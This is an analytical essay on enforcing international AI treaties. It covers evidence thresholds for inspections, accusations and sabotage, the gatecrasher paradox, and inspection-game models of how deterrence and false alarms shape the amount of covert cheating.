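**Acting averts only part of the loss.** The formula counts only the loss that a response averts. The ladder assumes that an attack averts an additional 40% of the total loss compared with an accusation. But a raid that destroyed one cluster might only delay a government that had other chips and knew how to use them. Iraq, for example, still had nuclear expertise after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. If the attack averted only an additional 1% of a loss of 1,000,000, the threshold would be 33% instead of 1.2%.

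This reply is weaker than it looks, because 1% of an enormous loss is still large. If the loss were 100,000,000, the threshold would again fall below 1%.

**Repeated errors destroy the means of detection.** This is the best of the three replies because it holds however large the catastrophe is. An enforcer who acts on a 1% chance of a covert programme will be wrong 99 times out of 100. If each false accusation had a 5% chance of making governments end inspections, inspections would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 false accusations. Later programmes would then be harder to find, and one of them could cause the same catastrophe.

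Let *L* be the loss from a missed programme, *m* the extra share of it that the harsher response averts, and *d* the increase in the chance of a later catastrophe if the suspect was innocent. A mistake then costs *a* + *d* × *L*, where *a* covers all the ordinary costs, and the threshold is

(*a* + *d* × *L*) ÷ (*a* + *d* × *L* + *m* × *L*)

As *L* grows, *a* matters less and the threshold approaches *d* ÷ (*d* + *m*). It stays above zero because a mistaken response can also make a catastrophe more likely. On the ladder, accusing averts 10% more of the loss than inspecting. If a false accusation raised the chance of a later catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the threshold for accusing would be at least 17%. If a mistaken attack raised it by 20 points, the threshold for attacking would be at least 33%.

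This reply is weaker if the enforcer thinks the danger is only weeks away, because there may then be little future detection to protect. A government could easily convince itself the danger is that close, so it should require separate evidence of this.

The extreme-stakes argument is therefore sound for responses that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but unreliable for dangerous ones. A government that fears extinction has good reason to inspect on slight suspicion and to spend heavily on detection. But in the bottom row of the table, the threshold for inspecting is so low that the enforcer would have to visit all 10,000 facilities, including those the first screen had cleared. The cost could not stay at 10 per innocent site, because governments would start refusing inspections and there would be too few inspectors.

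### Is a high probability enough for an accusation?

Suppose sales records prove that 600 of a country's 1,000 unregistered warehouses contain illegal AI clusters, but not which ones. Each warehouse then has a 60% chance of containing a cluster, just above the ladder's threshold for a public accusation. The formula would allow the enforcer to accuse all 1,000 owners, including the 400 who have done nothing wrong.

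Legal philosophers call this problem the gatecrasher paradox. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 version, 1,000 people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who slipped in. The organisers sue one spectator, knowing nothing else about him. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, enough to meet the civil standard, yet most people think he should win. If he loses, the organisers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

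Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the court needs evidence with a suitable causal link to what this man did. If a guard saw him climb the fence, his climbing caused the guard's testimony, but the number of unpaid seats has no such link to him. By this standard, a photograph of workers unloading AI chips at one warehouse would count against its owner, but the national total of 600 would not.

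In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking instead whether the evidence would probably have been different if the man had paid. The guard would probably not have reported him, but the organisers would have had almost the same figures. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher thought courts should care about this mainly because of incentives, since a spectator who will lose in court whether or not he pays has no legal reason to pay.

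Martin Smith's test is whether a mistake would need explaining. If the guard was wrong, there must be a reason, such as bad light or a grudge, but a random spectator turning out to have paid needs no explanation, because 499 people did.

Others accept that the organisers should win. Courts already convict people on DNA matches, whose strength is measured statistically, and a court that ignores good statistics will make more mistakes overall. This is a serious argument if the only aim is to reduce errors. But an accusation also blames someone, and an owner can hardly defend himself against a fact about 999 other buildings.

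Most remote evidence of a covert programme falls between the examples of the guard and the empty cash box. The machines inside a warehouse affect its thermal image, so the image is more than a statistic about other buildings. But it would look much the same if the machines were mining cryptocurrency, so it fails Enoch and colleagues' test, which an intercepted order to train an illegal model would pass.

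The objection doesn't apply to inspections, because inspecting a site doesn't require blaming anyone. The enforcer in the warehouse example could choose warehouses at random and soon find an illegal cluster. It could also accuse the government instead of the owners. The sales records can't show which warehouses contain illegal clusters, but they show that there are 600 such clusters in the country, and the agreement makes its government responsible for them.

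Another option is to accuse a government only of what the enforcer can prove. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate with verification a violation in itself. The enforcer could then state publicly that a government had refused a visit it was obliged to allow, without claiming to know what was in the building. The IAEA's finding against Iran in 2025 was largely of this kind.

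### What the proposals do with ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues list several increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. An enforcer could begin by asking for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It could then examine the suspicious company more closely by checking more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. Because this extra scrutiny would be burdensome, companies would have a reason to keep careful records. Similarly, the IAEA sometimes responds to an anomaly by having a nuclear plant's whole inventory established again, which is slow and expensive.

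If doubts remained, the two sides could agree to reveal more than usual. An automated check might normally report only whether a data centre complied. The enforcer could ask for more detailed results and, as a last resort, for permission to read the company's code. In an extreme case it could demand that some or all of the suspect's data centres shut down during the investigation. A shutdown would be expensive for an innocent company, and it would stop a violation only at sites the enforcer knew about.

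Their last suggestion is to impose part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability. It is aimed at governments that commit several small violations and keep each one ambiguous. If five incidents each had a 40% chance of being a real violation, none would reach the ladder's threshold for an accusation. But if they were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was real. Partial penalties would make this strategy less attractive. They would also fall on innocent countries with large AI industries, which would produce many ambiguous incidents by accident.

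Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state that attacked a suspected programme would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but not its evidence. Other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression or to retaliate. If governments did this, an attack would carry less risk and weaker evidence could justify it, but a government whose harmless data centre had been bombed would probably break the promise.

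*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes to avoid ambiguity by having the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, which would answer many questions that satellites and power meters can't. The companies would lose most of their secrets to a rival state, but Choussat and Khoja think determined spies could steal those secrets anyway.

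Their method depends on knowing which companies to inspect. To find hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that each country had declared, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check. A gap in those records would raise the problem of the 1,000 warehouses again.

If either country refused access, Choussat and Khoja say, the other could slow the refusing country's AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or subtle cyberattacks. Refusal would then trigger a harsh response without any estimate of how likely the country was to be guilty. This could be fair if the country had promised access, but it would be much harder to justify if the country had never agreed to inspections and might only be protecting military secrets.

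None of these proposals specifies how probable a violation should be before each response. Writing a percentage into a treaty might not help much, because governments would argue about whether the evidence had reached it. Specifying the kind of evidence required might be more practical. For example, a single unexplained flag could be enough for a visit, while a public accusation could require two sources that could not plausibly share the same mistake, including at least one specific to the site.

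Ambiguous findings would probably be most common in an agreement's first years. Friedman points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the monitoring systems it needs do not exist yet, although in the scenario nearly all computing power is accounted for in about three years. An enforcer with new and unreliable instruments should require strong evidence before making public accusations until it knows how often those instruments fail.

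### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of enforcement that needs no treaty, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to a superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could dominate them or might lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and if every government expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI powers.

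They set out their own escalation ladder. It begins with spying on developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. A state could then openly attack data centres or their power stations, first with cyberattacks and then with weapons. The last step is a wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hidden sabotage could be tempting because it seems to risk little. Suppose it caused a loss of 300 if the suspect was innocent and averted 700 of the original loss of 1,000 if the suspect was guilty. Sabotage would then be better than either inspecting or a public accusation whenever the probability of guilt was above 49%. An enforcer that followed the formula would go straight from inspecting to sabotage without ever accusing anyone, and the suspect would have no chance to answer the charge.

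But the figure of 300 is probably too low. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help to hide an attack. For the same reason, a government can mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing. Hiding an attack also conflicts with another of their recommendations, that each side's willingness to sabotage should be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack.

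*Superintelligence Strategy* sets no standard of evidence for sabotage. It says a state can expect sabotage if any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk. Beliefs about rival AI projects can be confident but poorly supported, such as the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which came from Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody mistakenly attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model, which would protect the owner's secrets. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But if an attack would do less harm, states would need less evidence to justify it, so remote data centres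 could become more likely targets.

*AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal*, a LessWrong critique of Plan A, expresses doubt that deterrence can work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other would detect one. The critique argues that there is no clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous. It compares this to a world where the only sign of a missile launch is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one might have happened.

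Nuclear warning systems have also raised false alarms. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found within minutes that there were no missiles. A government that suspected a rival of approaching superintelligence would have no comparable instrument to check.

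## How enforcement changes the amount of cheating

In the example of 10,000 facilities, there were five covert programmes however well the enforcer searched. In practice, governments would consider the chance of getting caught before starting a programme, so the base rate would depend partly on how well the enforcer searches. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, uses the term "myopic thinking" for the mistake of designing a better screening system while assuming that other countries will cheat as often as before.

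### Inspection games

Game theorists study these reactions with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who might gain by breaking the rules. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for RAND, an American research organisation, presents one of the first such models. It analyses how an inspector with a fixed number of visits should spread them over a longer series of events, such as tremors that instruments might record under a nuclear test ban.

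In a simple inspection game, an inspector can visit a country once in two years. The country can cheat in one of those years, and it knows whether the inspector has already come. If the inspector always chose the same one of the two years, the country would cheat in the other, so the inspector has to be unpredictable.

Suppose that cheating successfully is worth 1 to the country, getting caught is worth −1, and complying is worth 0. If the inspector visits in the first year with probability *x*, cheating that year is worth (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*, on average. Waiting is worth *x*, because the country can cheat safely in the second year if the inspector has already used the visit, and otherwise has to comply. The two are equal when *x* is one third. At any other value, the country could do better by choosing the year with the higher average payoff, so the inspector should save the visit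 for the second year two times out of three.

The same reasoning applies to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which caps challenge inspections at 20 a year. A country that had received its twentieth inspection by June would know that no more could come for months, so the enforcer should hold some inspections back.

Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's game to a country that cheats repeatedly, for example by diverting nuclear material until it has enough for a bomb. Under his assumptions, the best inspection schedule does not depend on how much the country has already got away with, so the inspector, who would not know this, can still follow it. He credits Michael Maschler with dropping the assumption, in 1966, that one side's loss is always the other's gain, and with studying an inspector who commits to a plan in advance. Later models allowed for false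 alarms.

### How often the enforcer has to inspect

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solves a simple arms-control game with false alarms. A similar game with one state and one enforcer needs five quantities:

- *b* is the state's gain from undetected cheating.
- *p* is the cost of punishment to the state.
- *i* is the probability that the enforcer inspects.
- *d* is the probability that an inspection detects a real programme.
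- *a* is the probability that an inspection leads the enforcer to punish an innocent state.

A state that cheats gets caught with probability *i* × *d* and loses *p*. Otherwise it gains *b*. Its average result is *b* − *i* × *d* × (*b* + *p*). A state that complies gains nothing and may still suffer a mistaken punishment, so its average result is −*i* × *a* × *p*. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

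*b* ≤ *i* × [*d* × (*b* + *p*) − *a* × *p*]

Suppose that cheating gains the state 10, punishment costs it 40, and an inspection detects 80% of real programmes.

| Chance that an inspected innocent state is punished | Lowest inspection rate that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 80% | Impossible |

In the first row, a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a state from cheating because it would lose four times as much from punishment as it stood to gain.

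In the last row, inspectors are as likely to condemn an innocent state as a guilty one, so complying gives no protection against punishment and a heavier penalty would not help. In the 50% row, doubling the penalty to 80 would cut the required inspection rate to 31%. But an innocent state already loses 10 on average from mistaken punishments, as much as it could gain by cheating successfully, and doubling the penalty would raise that loss to 12.5. Many governments would refuse to join such an agreement.

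Judging an inspection system only by how many violations it would detect is therefore a mistake. O'Neill reports that American intelligence agencies did this in the 1970s, when they called a 90–100% chance of detection "high confidence" without rating the risk of false alarms. He points out that an inspector could score perfectly on such a scale by declaring everyone guilty.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause AI development and can each restart if they catch the other cheating. With the paper's illustrative values, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret project, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Keeping that figure below 10% would require six times as much monitoring. With the same values, each country would pay for at most about a 49% chance of detection at the start of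 the pause, which is enough to deter cheating but not to catch it reliably.

Gan also finds that monitoring has to increase during a pause, because growing computing power lets secret projects that start later catch up with the leader faster. A project started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch up, while one started two years in would take under 6. In his main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country after about 19 months. His model assumes no false alarms. Including them would probably make that point arrive sooner, since they would weaken deterrence and make monitoring more expensive.

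### Why some cheating would remain

If every state complied, each inspection would waste money, and the enforcer would be tempted to stop inspecting. Once it stopped, states would again benefit from cheating. The only stable result in the simple game is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act unpredictably and neither can do better by changing its behaviour.

The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when the enforcer inspects at the lowest rate that deters. The enforcer also has to be indifferent, which determines how often the state cheats. Let *q* be the probability of cheating. Suppose that an undetected programme costs the enforcer 1,000, a detected one does no harm, and an inspection costs 5. Inspecting averts a loss of *q* × 0.8 × 1,000 on average, so the enforcer is indifferent when

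800 × *q* = 5

which gives a cheating rate of about 0.6%. If states cheated less often than this, inspections would not be worth their cost.

Now suppose that an inspection of an innocent state has a 5% chance of leading to a false accusation, which costs the enforcer 100. The equation becomes

800 × *q* = 5 + 0.05 × 100 × (1 − *q*)

and the cheating rate doubles to about 1.2%. In 10,000 inspections, the enforcer would visit about 124 cheats and catch 99 of them. It would also falsely accuse about 494 innocent states, so only about 17% of its accusations would be correct.

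| Cost of a false accusation to the enforcer | Cheating rate | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 500 | 3.6% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 53% |

When false accusations are more damaging, cheating increases because the enforcer is more reluctant to inspect. States notice this reluctance and cheat more, until cheating is common enough to make inspections worthwhile despite the risk of a mistake. Further down the table, a larger share of the enforcer's accusations are correct, but only because more states are guilty.

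The state's penalty does not appear in either equation for *q*, so in this equilibrium a harsher penalty would not change the cheating rate, though it would let the enforcer inspect less often. More accurate inspections would reduce cheating. For example, halving the chance of a false accusation to 2.5% would lower the cheating rate from 1.2% to 0.9%.

Cheaper inspections would also reduce cheating, but only up to a point. In Avenhaus's game, where inspections cost nothing, full compliance is stable if there are no false alarms and detection is likely enough. It is not stable if false alarms are possible, because an enforcer that expected full compliance would rather not risk one. With the numbers above, the risk of false accusations would keep the cheating rate at about 0.6% even if inspections were free.

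### Promising to inspect

An enforcer can escape this equilibrium if it commits to an inspection rate beforehand and states believe it. With a 5% chance of false accusation, it would have to inspect just over 26% of the time. If it promised 27%, every state in the model would do better to comply. The enforcer would still lose an average of 2.7 per state from inspections and some false accusations. Without the promise, its average loss would be about 12.4, which is the 1.2% cheating rate multiplied by the loss of 1,000.

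Maschler introduced the idea of inspector leadership, in which the enforcer must announce how often it will inspect but can keep the sites and dates secret. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) uses this idea to study which inspection strategies deter violations, because inspected parties nearly always comply in practice.

The promise to continue inspections would be hard to keep. After ten years without a violation, inspections would look wasteful, and a finance ministry would have a good case for cutting their budget. A treaty could guard against this by requiring a minimum number of random inspections and funding them several years ahead. The limit of 20 in the draft by Scher and colleagues would not prevent such cuts, because it is a maximum.

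The enforcer would also have to promise to follow up positive results that it expected to be wrong. If the 27% inspection rate deterred everyone, every accusation would be false. But if the enforcer therefore ignored positive results, a state could cheat without much risk. The best follow-up would be another inspection by a different method, which would still deter potential cheats.

### Why good enforcement finds so little

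In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half as much in fines as they cost. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. The low income from fines could therefore have meant that the inspectors were deterring people from riding without a ticket.

The low fine income the treasurer saw could also have partly reflected missed cheats rather than honest passengers. Avenhaus's model predicts that fines should just cover the cost of inspections. The actual frequency of checks roughly matched the model, but the income from fines fell short. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors and got away.

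The results of arms inspections can be just as ambiguous. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq found nothing wrong in the 1980s, when the country had a secret programme, and they also found nothing in early 2003, when it no longer had one.

A better verification system can leave the enforcer less certain that a particular suspect is cheating. It makes suspicious evidence more reliable, but it also makes cheating less likely, and the second effect can outweigh the first. O'Neill therefore argues that officials in the Reagan administration were wrong to aim for verification that would produce unambiguous evidence of Soviet violations.

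Suppose that under an old system 20% of states cheat, and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20. A state with a positive result is then 83% likely to be guilty. A new system doubles the likelihood ratio to 40 and deters most of the cheats, leaving only 2% of states cheating. A state with a positive result is now 45% likely to be guilty. Under the thresholds in the earlier ladder of responses, the enforcer could have accused the state publicly under the old system but should only inspect it further under the new one. The new system is still much better, because it prevents nine tenths of the cheating.

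Inspections that deter cheating find less of it, so an enforcer that judged its inspectors by the share of visits that found cheating would reward weak deterrence. After a decade with little cheating, it could also wrongly conclude that inspections were unnecessary and abolish them, even though they had kept cheating low.

### Telling success from failure

More inspections that find nothing would not necessarily settle the matter. If 10% of the visited sites had a programme and inspectors detected 80% of those programmes, 20 visits would find nothing about 19% of the time. That figure would rise to about 90% if the programmes were so well hidden that inspectors detected only 5% of them.

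The enforcer therefore needs a separate measure of its sensitivity. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system. A cooperative government could hide a harmless cluster of chips in its own country and see whether inspectors found it. If inspectors found nine out of ten of these clusters, a series of inspections that found nothing would be reassuring. The tests would have to be realistic, because a government that was cheating would have more time and money to hide its chips than a test team would.

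Discoveries by other means, such as whistleblowing, would also help check the inspectors' sensitivity. If whistleblowers exposed five programmes at sites that inspectors had visited, and the inspectors had already found four of them, the inspectors' sensitivity would probably be high. If the inspectors had found none, it would almost certainly be low, since inspectors with a sensitivity of 80% would miss all five only about once in 3,000 times. This assumes that each miss is independent and that the programmes insiders expose are about as well hidden as the others.

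The enforcer could test whether inspections change behaviour by announcing more frequent visits to a randomly chosen half of the sites and comparing minor breaches, such as undeclared small clusters, in the two halves. It would have to audit an equal random sample from each half, because the extra visits alone would turn up more breaches. Fewer breaches in the heavily inspected half would suggest deterrence, but they might also mean that site owners there had become better at hiding things, so the comparison would work best alongside hidden test clusters. It would also be weak evidence about a large state programme, whose sponsors would have more to gain than the owner of a small cluster.

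The most convincing evidence that enforcement deters cheating would be direct evidence of a government's reasoning. For example, an intercepted memo might show that officials rejected a secret project because they expected inspectors to find it, which would mean deterrence had worked at least once. But few such documents would become public, and a government that expected eavesdroppers might write one to mislead them.

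### False alarms as cover

False alarms can also help a state that is already cheating. After investigating dozens of alarms caused by innocent malfunctions, an enforcer may accept the same explanation for a real violation.

In the simple game, dismissing positive results lowers both the chance of catching a cheater and the chance of punishing an innocent state. If the enforcer dismissed half of them at random, it would have to inspect 53% of the time instead of 26% to deter cheating. If it dismissed three quarters, even inspecting every time would not deter it.

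The enforcer would probably take alarms seriously again eventually, because more cheating would make the remaining alarms more accurate. With a covert AI programme, though, it might learn that the alarms had become more accurate only after a serious miss. Comparing facilities could reduce the problem, since one with many more faults than similar sites would stand out even if each fault had a plausible excuse.

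### Where the model could mislead

The gains and losses in the simple game are invented, so 0.6% and 1.2% are not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more reliable, but they also depend on assumptions.

The game assumes that the enforcer knows what a state would gain by cheating. With a 5% chance of false punishment, deterring a state that would gain 40 instead of 10 would require a 65% inspection rate. No inspection rate would deter a state that expected to gain more than 150. A government that expected a secret lead in AI to be decisive might well expect to gain more than that, since nobody could then punish it, but one that feared losing control of the system might see no gain.

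The state in the game is also a single rational decision-maker. Real leaders may overestimate their ability to hide a project, and a company or a military unit may cheat without telling them. Governments are also unlikely to decide at random whether to break a treaty, so the cheating rate makes more sense as the share of many governments that would cheat in similar circumstances. But an agreement that depends on two countries has no large group to average over.

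Arms-control officials have often criticised game theorists for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that an analyst can show that a state has good reason to comply only by examining what it would gain by cheating. That seems right, and the analyst doesn't have to believe that most states want to cheat.

An enforcer watching several states also has to decide how to divide its inspectors. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, with two states the enforcer should send all its inspectors to one, chosen at random, if doubling a team more than doubles its chance of finding a programme. If each extra inspector adds less to that chance than the last, it should split them between the two states.

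Finally, the simple game has only one round, and a detection counts no matter how late it comes. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, after which discovering a violation is too late to meet the agreement's aims. If half of the detections came too late to stop the state from keeping its gain or to punish it, the effective detection rate would fall from 80% to 40%, and the required inspection rate would rise from 26% to 56%.

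The best time for an inspection also depends on what the state can observe. Avenhaus considers a site that receives a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one extra inspection during it, and assumes that both always detect a violation. If the state can see the extra inspection, the best time for it is the middle of the year. A state that cheats can then start in January or just after the extra inspection, and either way it is caught after six months. If the state has to choose its starting date without knowing when the extra inspection will take place, the inspector can pick the inspection date at random and cut the average time to detection to about 4.4 months.
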